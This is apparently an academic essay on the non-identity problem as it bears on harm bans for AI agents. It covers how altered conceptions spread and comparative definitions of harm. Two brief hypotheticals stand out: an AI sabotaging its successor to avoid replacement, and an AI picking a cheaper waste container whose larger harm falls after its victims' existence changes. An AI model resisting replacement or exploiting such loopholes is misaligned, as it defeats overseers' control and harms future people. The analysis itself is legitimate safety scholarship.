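The new railway timetable changes about 44 conceptions a day, or some 16,000 in its first year. The world has 132 million births a year, so nearly everyone born is still someone who would have been born anyway. According to the third premise, the change then spreads to nearly everyone born later.

A changed conception can affect later births in three ways. The first is descent, in which the babies born because of the new timetable grow up and have children who would not otherwise have existed. The second is contact. Long before they have children, these babies change the days of their parents, neighbours and classmates, some of whom then conceive different children. The third is weather. The trains and everyone on them stir the air, which may eventually change the weather for couples on the other side of the world, and so change which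 children they conceive. On simple assumptions, descent takes about a thousand years to reach everyone, contact takes a few decades, and weather takes weeks or months.

### Lenman's bandit

James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) gives a well-known account of how such effects multiply. Shiller (2020) quotes its main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. In southern Germany, a hundred years before the birth of Jesus, a bandit called Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Lenman supposes that Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If Richard had killed her, Hitler would never have existed, so Hitler's millions of victims are also victims of Richard's decision to spare her.

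Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), his argument begins with the claim that "massive and inscrutable causal ramification" is plausibly normal for acts that change who exists, and also for acts that lead to such acts. Shiller illustrates the second group with someone choosing a breakfast cereal. The choice changes what a roommate eats for breakfast and then the roommate's dinner plans, so that two friends have sex at a slightly different time and conceive a different child. If even breakfast has effects like these, the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman objected that a consequentialist could then hardly ever know whether an act was right, even in the case of Hitler starting the Holocaust.

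One reply in the handout is that the Holocaust might have happened even if Hitler had never been born. That would weaken Lenman's case, which depends on history turning out better or worse, not just on different people being born. The argument about AI depends only on different people being born. Even if another dictator had done everything Hitler did, different Europeans would have been born afterwards.

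The same distinction helps with an older objection from G. E. Moore, who suggested in the early twentieth century that the effects of any one act shrink over time to "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area", because other causes come to matter more. Shiller thinks Moore may not have grasped how one change in who is born leads to many more, since he wrote before people understood much about genetics. But Shiller defends a version of Moore's conclusion, on the assumption that the past doesn't settle how many later events will turn out.

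Shiller imagines two coins, one that lands heads 98 per cent of the time and one that lands tails 98 per cent of the time. Someone starts tossing one coin and switches to the other whenever a toss goes against the current coin's bias. The hundredth toss matches the first coin's bias a little under 51 per cent of the time, so the choice of first coin has almost no effect on it. In the same way, Richard's decision may have made almost no difference to the chance that twentieth-century Europe would have a genocidal dictator.

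This seems plausible as a claim about dictators, but it doesn't bring back the people who would otherwise have been born. As Shiller says, Angie has descendants only in the futures where Richard spares her. Shiller also estimates that, even if exactly the same couples have children, the number of possible sets of newborns in a single year has about 1.8 billion digits. Once a disturbance has changed who is born, later accidents have no realistic chance of restoring the original people.

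### Descent

Suppose that everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years. A person who exists only because of the new timetable then has two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren. If nobody could have had different parents, none of these descendants could have existed without that person. The number doubles each generation, and

2^33 ≈ 8.6 billion,

so it passes the present world population of 8.2 billion after 33 doublings, or about 1,000 years.

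Pure doubling slightly overstates the speed of the spread near the end, because descendants start having children with each other. If couples form at random, a child is unaffected only when both parents are, so the unaffected share of the population is squared each generation. After 33 generations about 35 per cent of people are still unaffected. That share falls to 12, 1.5 and then 0.02 per cent over the next three generations, so the correction adds only about 90 years.

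The birth rate makes little difference to how fast the change spreads. If people have fewer children, the line of descent grows more slowly, but so does the population, and every child still has two parents. The affected share of the population therefore roughly doubles each generation while it is small. Susanna Manrubia, who helped develop models of this kind, assumed a constant population, but *Scientific American* reports that she thinks the results still apply in the real world. Population size also matters little. Humphrys Family Tree, a genealogy website, gives 29 generations for a population of 500 million and 33 for 8 billion.

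A line of descent can also die out. If the number of children each person has varies randomly around an average of two (following a Poisson distribution), about one line in five eventually dies out, and the doubling model describes the rest.

Statisticians have studied the same process in reverse, by asking how long ago the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive today lived. Chang (1999), in *Recent common ancestors of all present-day individuals*, modelled a population in which each person has two parents drawn at random. If the population is a large number *N*, that ancestor lived about log2 *N* generations ago. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, runs the calculation forwards. If the population stays at eight billion, then in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, at least one person living now will be an ancestor of everybody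 alive.

This matches the doubling model, but it concerns the person whose descendants spread fastest. *Our vast shared family tree* (Graham Coop, 2017) reports that even the slowest surviving lines spread to the whole population within about 1.77 log2 *N* generations. With today's population, that is 58 generations, or some 1,750 years. These lines take so long because they may pass through a single child in each of many generations before they start to grow.

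Both figures assume that a farmer in Peru is as likely to have children with someone in Mongolia as with a neighbour. Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, replaced this assumption with populations that exchange only a few migrants in each generation. According to Hawks, this moved the most recent common ancestor back to between 3,000 and 4,000 years ago, and to about 3,400 years ago in the most detailed version. Isolation slows the spread less than one might expect, because a migrant who has children in a new population adds all of their own ancestors to its ancestry. Olson, in *Research on Ancestry*, explains that human mating patterns form a "small world" network, in which occasional links between clusters make the whole behave much like a single cluster.

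Those simulations rely on guesses about migration in the distant past. Hawks thinks the guesses were probably too low, and that movement over the last 500 years has done more than anything earlier to connect the world's family trees. A line of descent that starts today should therefore spread faster than in the simulations, though probably not as fast as under random mating.

A change in who is born cannot spread by descent to a population while it has no children with outsiders. Hawks considers Tasmania the strongest historical case. Rising seas cut it off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and there is no evidence that anyone crossed the strait again until European ships arrived in the 1600s. If a Roman emperor had changed who was born in Italy, the descendants of those people could not have reached Tasmania for well over a thousand years. British colonists arrived in 1803, bringing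 disease and killing many of the inhabitants. Within a century, every remaining descendant of the Aboriginal Tasmanians also had ancestors from elsewhere. Some groups in the Amazon and the Andaman Islands still refuse contact with outsiders. Hawks says they belong to the worldwide web of ancestry, but a new line of descent could take a very long time to reach them.

Hawks adds that most people alive today have probably inherited no DNA from their most recent common ancestor. Each parent passes on only half of their DNA, so a distant ancestor's contribution can disappear. But those people would not exist without that ancestor, because some of their later forebears would never have been born.

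### Contact

The descent model leaves out everything people do apart from having children. MacAskill and Mogensen give the example of saving a child's life. The child may grow up to have children and grandchildren, and each of these people will also affect when, and with whom, people outside the family have children. Even a baby has this effect, because if it cries at night when another baby would have slept, its parents, their colleagues and the neighbours all have a slightly different day.

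Someone born from a changed conception may later marry a person who would otherwise have married somebody else. That somebody else then marries a different partner, who would also have married another person, and so on. This chain takes a couple of decades to start, but it changes the eggs as well as the sperm, so it would change who is born even if small delays made no difference to which sperm succeeds.

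To see how fast contact could work, suppose the number of altered conceptions starts at one a year and doubles every year. After 27 years it reaches

2^27 ≈ 134 million,

which is slightly more than all the births in the world. If the doubling took ten years instead of one, the same process would take 270 years. Nobody has measured the real rate.

At one birth for every 22,700 person-days, one altered conception a year corresponds to about 62 people whose days all differ from what they would have been. For the number of altered conceptions to double every year, the number of such people must also double, so each of them must lastingly change the days of one new person a year. A bus driver may affect hundreds of people in a morning, so if tiny differences are enough to change a conception, doubling probably takes far less than a year. If only delays of several minutes count, and most of those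 disappear by the evening, it may take more than a year.

Steady doubling is also too simple an assumption, because people mostly meet people they already know, and as the change spreads, more of those people will already have been affected. The spread would therefore slow within a town before reaching the next one. But flights, phone calls and deliveries connect distant places much faster than migrants who have to settle and have children. Groups that refuse outside contact would again be among the last affected.

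### Weather

A change in the weather could affect even those groups. If rain starts an hour earlier than it would have, people stay indoors, hurry home or cancel their plans, whether or not they have met anyone the original act affected. This depends on whether something as small as moving a few trains can change when it rains, and on how long that would take.

The climate physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, argues that very small disturbances can change large weather systems within about two weeks. He draws on work by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz noted that forecast errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small swirls of air inside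 the clouds double faster still.

In a paper of 1969, Lorenz suggested that this puts a limit on forecasting that better measurements cannot remove. Palmer explains the idea with a forecasting model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can predict large weather systems seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model include smaller movements of air. But if errors in those movements grow twice as fast, the forecast gains only three and a half days, and halving the boxes again adds only half as much. Even if this went on forever, the total would be

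7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days.

On this reasoning, a disturbance at the smallest scale would grow to affect a whole weather system in about two weeks. By then, according to Lorenz, two atmospheres that began almost the same would differ as much as two states of the atmosphere picked at random. Spreading around the world would presumably take longer, so weeks or months is a safer estimate of the time until births everywhere are affected.

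Simulations give this some support. Tobias Selz and George Craig ran pairs of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions, then made the initial differences a thousand times smaller. The small-scale differences grew rapidly in models based on physics, but not in an AI forecasting model. Palmer attributes this to the AI model's training data, where small-scale errors are already as large as they can get. However, the initial differences were spread across the whole atmosphere, whereas a butterfly or a train would disturb the air in one place.

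*Butterfly effects* (Pielke, Shen and Zeng 2024) replies to Palmer that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas. It argues that friction between air molecules dominates at such a small scale, so the disturbance dies out instead of growing. It does not reject the separate claim that the *equations* of motion are sensitive to their starting conditions. *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon* (Campbell 2025) quotes Roger Pielke's answer as "a categorical NO". His co-author Bo-Wen Shen says more cautiously that nobody has proved or disproved the idea. Palmer, for his part, acknowledges that nobody knows whether the two-week limit follows rigorously from the equations of fluid motion.

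This dispute has limited bearing on births, because even without a tornado, a shower that falls at a different time can be enough to change who is conceived. The objection also depends on how small a butterfly is, and a train pushes aside far more air. Reorganising all of a city's trains would probably change the following month's weather, though nobody has shown this. If someone only turns over in bed, Pielke and his colleagues may be right that the disturbance disappears.

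MacAskill and Mogensen think their argument does not need chaos theory, the study of systems in which small differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. They mention that Nye (2014) uses it to reach similar conclusions, but they call it "a red herring" for two reasons. First, systems that are not chaotic can also be highly sensitive to their starting conditions. Descent is a good example, since repeated doubling turns one birth into billions. Second, chaotic systems often have a stable overall pattern despite their disorder in detail, which can make them less sensitive to small disturbances than some simpler systems.

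They are right that chaos is unnecessary, because descent and contact spread the change without it. Their second reason is weaker when it comes to births. July in Chicago will be warmer than January however unpredictable the daily weather is, and a butterfly won't change that. But a couple's evening depends on whether it rains that night, and chaos does affect that. Chaos therefore still matters to how fast the change spreads.

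### Why the published estimates differ

Philosophers have given very different figures for how long an act takes to change who exists, mostly because they measured different things.

| Source | What starts the change | When the count stops | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | A social or economic policy for a whole community | Nobody living there would have been born under both policies | One or two centuries |
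| MacAskill and Mogensen | One act by one person | Everyone the act affects also owes their existence to it | Hundreds or thousands of years |
| Hawks | One person living now | Everyone in the world is their descendant | About 1,000 years |

Parfit's policy affects everyone in the community from the beginning, so the change doesn't have to spread from a single birth. As the policy altered more marriages and dates of conception, the share of people who owed their existence to it would grow "like ripples in a pool". Parfit offered no calculation, but asked readers how many of them would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Schwartz's figure of about six generations, or 180 years, is in the same range.

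Even the lower end of Parfit's range leaves very little time for the change to spread. Everyone alive when the policy begins would have been born under either policy, and some of the babies among them will live for a hundred years. So even if the policy changed every conception from the next day onwards, Parfit's condition would not hold for about a century. Parfit also relied only on the one-month form of his claim. Counting every change of sperm would bring the date forward, but not to before the last of those babies had died.

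MacAskill and Mogensen consider a much smaller act, such as a trip to buy milk. They defend their paralysis argument (that rules against harm require people to do as little as possible) against the objection that soon there would be nobody left for the trip to harm. They reply that many of the trip's victims would have existed without it. A driver who exists only because someone went out for milk might run over a pedestrian who would have been born in any case. Such pedestrians become rare only once the change in who is born has spread through nearly the whole population, which they expect to take hundreds or thousands of years.

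Thousands of years would be a reasonable estimate if the change spread only by descent. But if milliseconds matter as much as they believe, contact should spread it much faster. If the number of altered conceptions doubled every year, nearly all conceptions would be different within about three decades of the first. The last people who would have existed anyway would then die about 130 years after the trip to buy milk. The longer estimate would be plausible only if contact had very little effect, or if most small delays disappeared before they could change a conception.

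## What a superhuman agent changes in the argument

The fourth premise is that a superhuman agent disturbs people's lives widely and constantly. One could object that the agent's power adds nothing to the argument. MacAskill and Mogensen think that even a drive to buy milk eventually changes the identity of nearly everyone born. A narrow prohibition on harm would then eventually stop protecting people from the effects of the driver's choices, just as it does with the agent's, yet nobody concludes that drivers can ignore the prohibition.

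The driver and the powerful agent may well end up changing the same number of births. But the agent reaches that number sooner, and it can foresee harms that will happen after everyone now alive has died and account for them in its plans.

### Speed, foresight and planning

Suppose a driver's trip alters one conception in its first year, while an agent's choice alters a million. If the number of altered conceptions doubles every year, the agent's change reaches all the world's births in about seven years, and the driver's in about 27. If it doubles every ten years, the agent's change takes about 70 years and the driver's about 270. The agent's head start is 20 doublings in both cases, which is 20 years in the first and 200 in the second. The head start is shortest if MacAskill and Mogensen are right that a difference of milliseconds can change who is conceived, because the driver's change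 then spreads quickly too.

A difference of two decades in how soon an act changes nearly every birth can decide whether a narrow prohibition covers someone. Suppose an act makes ten-year-olds ill 25 years later, and the number of altered conceptions doubles every year. When those children were born, 15 years after the act, the driver's trip was changing only about one birth in 4,000. Nearly all of them would have existed anyway, so the prohibition covers them. The agent had been changing nearly every birth for eight years by then, so the prohibition covers almost none of the children its act made ill.

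The driver is also unlikely to know about the illness. MacAskill and Mogensen assume that people have no more reason to expect harm than benefit from the remote effects of their actions. The harms an ordinary person can foresee mostly happen within a few years, to people who would exist in any case, so the comparative test works in the cases where that person would think of using it. An agent with better forecasts might know that a tank will leak in 150 years. It could know this without the much stranger ability to predict which people will be born and live nearby. Governments already make some choices like this, as in Parfit's example of the risky energy policy, so the agent differs from them in degree.

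A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* distinguishes making a difference to who is born from making particular births more likely. The contributor's mother made their birth more likely by marrying their father, while her schoolteacher only made a difference to who was born. On this view, the driver who delays traffic does not cause the births that follow in the sense that matters to deontologists, but someone who works in a fertility clinic may. This distinction might affect whom we blame, but it does not change the comparative test. If the contributor would never have existed without the schoolteacher, nothing the schoolteacher did could have left the contributor worse off than they would otherwise have been.

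Foresight becomes more worrying when an agent uses it to choose between plans. Suppose an AI system has to bury toxic waste and can buy two kinds of container. The first leaks a little after 20 years. The second is cheaper and leaks far more, but only after 150 years. The narrow prohibition rules out the first, because many of its victims are already alive, but permits the second. If the system picks the best permitted option and counts cost in its ranking, it will buy the second, even if it has no ill will towards future people. A waste company could follow the same reasoning, but few companies plan that far ahead.

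### A system already in use

ChatGPT gives an idea of the scale, although it is not a superhuman agent in the sense of the argument. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in December 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Suppose that using it alters one day a week in each user's life. The world has 16.0 births a year per 1,000 people, according to INED's *All countries*, which uses United Nations projections for 2026. The altered days in any one week should then contain about

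1.2 billion × 0.016 ÷ 365 ≈ 52,600

conceptions that lead to a birth. That is about 170 times as many as the new railway timetable affects in a week. Over a year it comes to 2.7 million, or 2 per cent of all births, and fewer than six doublings would take the change from there to every birth in the world.

The calculation treats each weekly user as one person who is as likely to have a child as the average person. The weekly figure would be 27,000 if all the users had Europe's birth rate and 99,000 if they had Africa's. According to Our World in Data's *Birth rate* (2026), a country with a younger population also tends to have more births per 1,000 people, even if each woman has the same number of children. Babies do not use chatbots and very old people probably use them less, so the true figure for ChatGPT's users may be higher than the world average suggests.

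The calculation also counts each parent as half a conception. If no user's partner used ChatGPT on the same day, the number of conceptions exposed to a disturbance would double to about 105,000 a week.

A much larger uncertainty is how often a conversation with ChatGPT changes the rest of the day. If the change lasts until a couple has sex on only a tenth of those days, about 5,300 conceptions a week could be affected. Someone who reads replies for ten minutes instead of going to bed is delayed long enough that we don't need the claim about milliseconds.

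Software that runs errands can also disturb people who never use it. Dots, an OpenAI agent launched in September 2026, can book restaurant tables and order groceries, according to dpa-AFX. OpenAI says it will soon manage schedules and take part in meetings. If Dots books a table at 8:00 instead of 7:30, it changes the evening for the couple and for their waiter. The number of people an agent can affect may also grow quickly. In *OpenAI*, an interview with the company's Adam Fry, Kantrowitz reports that ChatGPT went from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in 60 days. On the same assumptions, the 200 million added users account for about 8,800 of the 52,600 conceptions.

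### Compared with what?

The figure of 52,600 compares each user's day with the same day without ChatGPT, and a different baseline gives a very different number. If ChatGPT had sent one user a slightly different recipe, it would have altered one day of one person's life. The chance that such a day contains a conception that leads to a birth is about 1 in 11,400, counting the conception in full because only one parent's day has changed. Like the trip to buy milk, the choice between the two replies affects hardly anyone at first and perhaps nearly everyone born several decades later. But if the baseline is that OpenAI never released ChatGPT, most newborns may be identity-dependent within only a few years.

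Whether a particular child has suffered harm can also depend on the baseline. Suppose an AI system has run a city's waterworks for fifty years. It then switches to a cheaper treatment chemical, which damages the kidneys of a five-year-old girl called Lena.

| Baseline | Would Lena exist? | How would she fare? | Does the switch harm her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system keeps using the old chemical | Yes | She would be healthy | Yes |
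| The system does nothing that morning, and the water goes untreated | Yes | She would be at least as ill | No |
| The city never installed the system | Almost certainly not | She would have no life to compare | No |

The last baseline, "Leave nobody worse off than if we had never installed you", protects fewer people every year, as those who would have existed without the system die and are replaced by people who would not have. A designer might still find it attractive because it sounds like a demand that the system improve people's lives. The first baseline does much better because it protects everyone who exists when the system acts, including a child born the day before. But it still gives little protection against slow effects, such as those of a chemical that builds up in the soil for a century.

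MacAskill and Mogensen's wording of the comparative account may seem to settle which baseline to use, because it requires that the victim also exist in the nearest possible world where the agent does not perform the act. If the act is switching chemicals, that world is presumably one where the system keeps the old chemical, not one where the city never bought the system.

However, the test gives no baseline until someone has decided what the act is. If a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, the nearest world without that exact message may be one where it gives the same advice with a comma in a different place, and the victim is no better off there. To get the right answer, we have to describe the act as giving the bad advice rather than sending that exact message. And if the act is installing the waterworks system, the nearest world without it is one where Lena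 was never born.

### One act or many

That decision is especially difficult when many acts together determine who is born. Tomlin (2022), in *The Impure Non-Identity Problem*, imagines an officer who orders 2,000 soldiers to lay one landmine each. If they lay at least 1,000 mines, the local families move away and have different children than they would have had at home. Years later, each mine injures one of these children.

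Each soldier harms a child, even though the 2,000 acts together harm nobody. Without the officer's order, none of the injured children would have existed, so the order made none of them worse off. But if only one soldier had refused, the other 1,999 mines would still have driven the families away, so the same children would have been born and one of them would have escaped injury.

If 2,000 copies of one AI system lay the mines instead, the narrow prohibition stops them when the designer applies it to each copy's act separately, but not when the designer applies it to the whole operation. In a variant of Tomlin's case, the officer presses a button that releases all the mines. This single act makes nobody worse off, although the same children suffer the same injuries. Tomlin asks whether the officer would have a moral reason to press the button instead of giving the order, and whether that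 reason would remain if the button injured one more child. An AI developer could face the same choice between running 2,000 copies and running one system that controls every machine.

An AI and its copies may all be one agent. D'Alessandro discusses whether an AI would regard its later versions and duplicates as itself. A slightly modified version resembles a patient after brain surgery, who is still the same person. A duplicate is harder to classify, but some theories of personal identity imply that it is the same person as the original. Alternatively, the original might be responsible for its duplicates as a parent is for a child.

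Counting the copies as one agent does not settle the matter, because one agent can perform many acts. In Tomlin's example, a company has two lakeside factories, each with a pollution monitor. If the company fires both monitors, each finds a better job, moves to the other's lake and has a different child there from the one they would otherwise have had. The pollution at each lake then affects the child who grows up there. Firing the first monitor harms the second monitor's child, who would have lived by the first lake anyway, and firing the second monitor harms the first one's child. But if the company had fired neither, neither child would have existed. The head of the company can therefore truthfully think both "I will harm two children" and "I will harm nobody".

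Tomlin considers a view on which harming someone is twice as hard to justify as causing a worse-off person to exist instead of a better-off one. If we apply this separately to the officer and the soldiers, the officer might be justified in giving an order that every soldier ought to refuse. Tomlin suggests it may be better to judge them alike, or to treat such cases as falling between the two kinds of act. The more authority the officer has, and the more the officer intends the soldiers' acts, the more reason there is to judge the acts together. It also matters whether each act does some good by itself or only as part of the whole.

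By that last test, we should judge ChatGPT's replies one at a time, since an answer to one user is useful whatever ChatGPT tells the others. A thousand copies building a dam would be different, because the dam is no use until it is finished. A narrow prohibition would therefore restrict copies less the more closely they work together, which is awkward. Tomlin notices a similar reversal among people. An act that leads to harm through someone else's independent choice is normally easier to justify than doing the harm oneself, but in these cases a tight chain of command makes the injuries easier to justify.

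Tomlin's cases depend on single acts having little effect on who is born. But a soldier who refused to lay a mine would spend that day differently, and so would the people around him. If these effects double each year, his refusal alone would change nearly all births within about three decades. His refusal would not give a child born after that an injury-free life, because that child would never have existed. So the two ways of counting acts conflict mainly over people who are already alive or will be born fairly soon. Tomlin cites John Broome's claim that it is "extraordinarily unlikely" that a typical person's lifetime emissions, some 800 tons of carbon dioxide, leave nobody worse off. This could be true even if those emissions change who lives in the twenty-third century, because they can also affect people who would have existed anyway.

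A designer could apply the prohibition to each act and to all the acts together, and forbid anything that fails either test. This would stop the 2,000 copies, but not the single system with the button. It would also miss another of Tomlin's cases, in which a country keeps emitting greenhouse gases. At one level of emissions, the plant that provides most of the country's income dies out. At another, floods cause a migration that changes who is born. No single emission makes the difference at either level, and without the emissions as a whole, the next generation would have been different people. So no one counts as harmed under either test.

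If the migration comes first, Tomlin thinks the next generation may still have a complaint. The country could have stopped emitting after their existence was settled but before the plant died, so the later emissions together made them worse off. A designer could cover this case by also testing smaller groups of acts.

Suppose an AI has emitted enough to kill the plant but not enough to cause the migration. If it stops, its emissions will have left the next generation worse off. If it continues until different people are born, they will be just as poor, but no worse off than they would otherwise have been. Tomlin finds it counterintuitive that this could be a reason to continue, but a narrow prohibition that took the AI's past emissions into account would give it that reason.

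### Whether an agent could leave births unchanged

An agent could avoid these problems if it never changed who was born. MacAskill and Mogensen consider a person who seals themselves in a bomb shelter in Utah, where nothing they do can affect anyone outside. But they would first have to buy the shelter, travel there and stock it with food, which would disturb other people's lives.

Isolation would be easier for an AI, because its developers could build it on a computer with no connection to anything else. Their work would change who was born, but the AI itself would not have acted. The isolation would end once someone read one of its answers and did something differently as a result. Even if nobody read them, the computer's heat might eventually change the weather.

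If an agent acts rarely, it only postpones the change. Reducing the conceptions it alters from 52,600 a week to one would delay the spread by about 16 doublings, or about 16 years if the number doubles every year and 160 years if it doubles every ten.

Once people rely on a system, its silence also affects who is born. If ChatGPT stopped answering tomorrow, 1.2 billion people would spend part of the week doing something else, and some of them would conceive different children as a result. D'Alessandro expects people would probably replace an AI that ignored many of their requests. The replacement would then affect births too, and if the first system sabotaged its successor to prevent this, it would disturb still more lives.

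An agent can therefore avoid changing who is born only relative to a particular baseline, and only by doing almost exactly what that baseline specifies. The agent has to stay silent if the baseline is silence, or send the same replies at the same moments if the baseline is the service people already use.

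## Whom a comparative ban on harm still protects

An AI that does anything useful will change who is born, so how much a ban on harm achieves depends on how the ban treats people who would not otherwise have existed.

To state the comparative account exactly, let w(*p*, *a*) be how well person *p*'s life goes if the agent does *a*, and w(*p*, *b*) how well it goes under the baseline *b*. The act harms *p* if and only if

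w(*p*, *a*) < w(*p*, *b*).

Lena is five, and the new water treatment damages her kidneys. Her life has a score with either the old chemical or the new one. If it scores 50 with the new chemical and would have scored 80 with the old one, the switch harms her.

Omar is born a century after an AI system buries toxic waste near his town. The waste makes him ill, and his life also scores 50. If the system had buried the waste elsewhere, his grandparents would never have met, so w(Omar, *b*) has no obvious value. If the designer leaves it blank, it isn't true that Omar would have been better off, so the burial doesn't harm him. If the designer enters zero, on the view that never existing is neither good nor bad, the burial still doesn't harm him, because 50 is not less than 0. Entering 80, the score of some healthier child who would have lived in the town, wouldn't show that Omar is worse off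 than he would have been, because that score describes another child's life.

Courts have faced this problem in "wrongful life" cases, in which a child with a serious genetic disorder sues medical professionals who failed to warn the parents or to test properly. Better care could not have cured this child, but it would have let the parents have a different, healthier one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, negligence law requires that the mistake made the child worse off, so most courts have rejected such claims.

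### Depletion and the Risky Policy

Parfit's best-known example is a community that must either deplete or conserve certain resources. Compared with Conservation, Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. In one version, Lesser Depletion, the later people are still much better off than we are now. In the other, Greater Depletion, they are only about as well off as people will be over the next century. Parfit drew the effects as curves without numbers, but invented scores make the comparison easier to follow.

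| Policy | Next two centuries | Later centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 60 | 100 |
| Lesser Depletion | 65 | 80 |
| Greater Depletion | 65 | 60 |

Someone who lives in 2100 and would exist under either policy scores 65 under Depletion and 60 under Conservation, so Depletion benefits them. Someone who lives in 2400 scores 60 under Greater Depletion and would never have existed under Conservation. Nobody scores lower than they would have under Conservation, so the ban permits even Greater Depletion.

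The ban may also forbid Conservation if the community already depletes the resource and treats that as the baseline. Switching to Conservation would then lower the score of everyone now alive from 65 to 60. They are all necessary people, so the switch would harm them, and a strict ban would rule it out however much it would improve life in later centuries.

The ban permits depletion only because the decline starts late. Parfit assumed that after one or two centuries, nobody in the community would have been born under both policies. If the resource ran out after 40 years, everyone over 40 would have been alive when the community made its choice, so the ban would protect them.

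The same reasoning applies to the Risky Policy, which causes a nuclear catastrophe after two centuries. People can deserve blame for an injury even if it leaves the victim better off. In Parfit's example, you lose a leg in a crash caused by a drunk driver, and a year later the injury saves you from being conscripted and killed in a war. The driver is still to blame, because he could not have known this would happen. That reason for blame doesn't apply to a community that understands how policies change births, because it knows that its victims will be no worse off. An AI that had worked through the argument would also know this, so under a comparative ban it would have a better excuse than an AI that had never come across the non-identity problem.

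Parfit's contrast with the lazy technician, who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, works only if checking the tank would not have changed who was born. If changes in who is born spread by contact within decades, it would have. A technician who stops to check a tank gets home later, and two centuries is ample time for that delay to change nearly everyone born. His laziness would then harm nobody in the comparative sense either, and the ban would cover neither ordinary negligence nor large policies.

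### Definitions of harm written for AI

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, and noted that stakeholders had asked for a definition. Several groups of researchers have tried to write one precise enough for a machine to use.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula. They begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent of patients alive, but one patient in ten dies from Treatment 2 who would have recovered without it, while Treatment 1 kills nobody. To capture the difference, the formula compares the patient's actual utility (how good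 the outcome is for them) with their utility under some default action, such as no treatment:

harm = the average of max(0, default utility − actual utility).

The average is over the ways things might have gone under the default, and the max means only losses count. An AI can then maximise the person's utility minus λ times the harm, where a larger λ makes it more averse to causing harm.

The formula needs a utility for the same person under both actions, but does not specify one for somebody who would never have existed under the default. If the designer enters zero for Omar, the harm is max(0, 0 − 50), which is zero. Raising λ would not make the AI more careful about him, because λ would still multiply zero.

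Adding up harm over a whole society does not help. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a simple method that gives each person in a population a probability of suffering one unit of harm and adds up the probabilities. If harm is comparative, Omar's probability is zero, so a policy that made a billion people like him ill would add nothing to the total.

Both groups developed a method for a different problem that could bring Omar back under the ban's protection. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so on a simple comparison Alice has not harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by ignoring the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. They compare what happened with a world in which Alice leaves the clubs alone and Eve still doesn't take them. A designer could likewise ignore the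 effect of the burial on who is born. The comparison would then be with a world in which Omar exists and there is no waste near his town, so the burial would count as harming him.

The definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* has two main conditions. The outcome must be worse for the person than a default level of utility, and the act must have caused this outcome instead of a better one. The modeller may hold some facts fixed when deciding what caused what. If Omar's existence is one of those facts, the burial harms him, provided the default is a healthy life. But it does not *strictly* harm him. Strict harm also requires that the alternative would not really have led to something worse, and the alternative here is never existing, which scores lower than his life does.

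Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict about a self-driving car that avoids a more serious crash by steering into a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob. If the car had only those two options, the manufacturer can admit that it harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified. A company that buried waste near Omar's town could make a similar argument.

It is unclear whether the modeller may hold Omar's existence fixed, because Beckers and colleagues do not allow anyone to fix one part of an outcome while changing the rest. The modeller can't fix his existence if it is part of the outcome for him, but can if it is a separate step on the way to that outcome. Their definition is close to one that Bontly proposed in a 2016 paper on the non-identity problem, so its connection to that problem may be more than an accident of the mathematics.

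Richens and colleagues object to holding facts fixed so freely. They describe an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. If the modeller holds fixed that the first sniper doesn't fire, the officer's decision counts as harming the soldier, even though he would have died either way. One could make the same complaint about Omar, who could never have grown up healthy. Their own method of ignoring selected effects is open to similar abuse, and they let whoever applies the formula decide which effects to ignore.

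Adding baselines doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) compares people's lives with two alternatives, a world without the AI companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. If a companion keeps a man talking late into the night and he later conceives a different child as a result, that child would probably not exist in either alternative.

Other definitions can avoid the problem because they don't compare two possible lives of the same person. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm with a quantity that might stand for a sensitive feature of the environment. For example, a river can be dirtier than it would have been, regardless of who lives beside it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish comparative harm, which they call "counterfactual", from "interventionist"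 harm. A treatment causes interventionist harm if similar patients can expect a worse outcome with it than without it. Doctors can estimate this from a clinical trial, where the treated and untreated patients are different people.

One could apply the same idea to Depletion by comparing the average person born in 2300 under each policy. The invented scores average 60 under Greater Depletion and 100 under Conservation, so Depletion counts as harmful. This comparison goes beyond what Sarvet and Stensrud propose, since each of their patients could have received either treatment. It also drops the claim that any particular person is worse off, so a ban based on it would no longer be a narrow prohibition.

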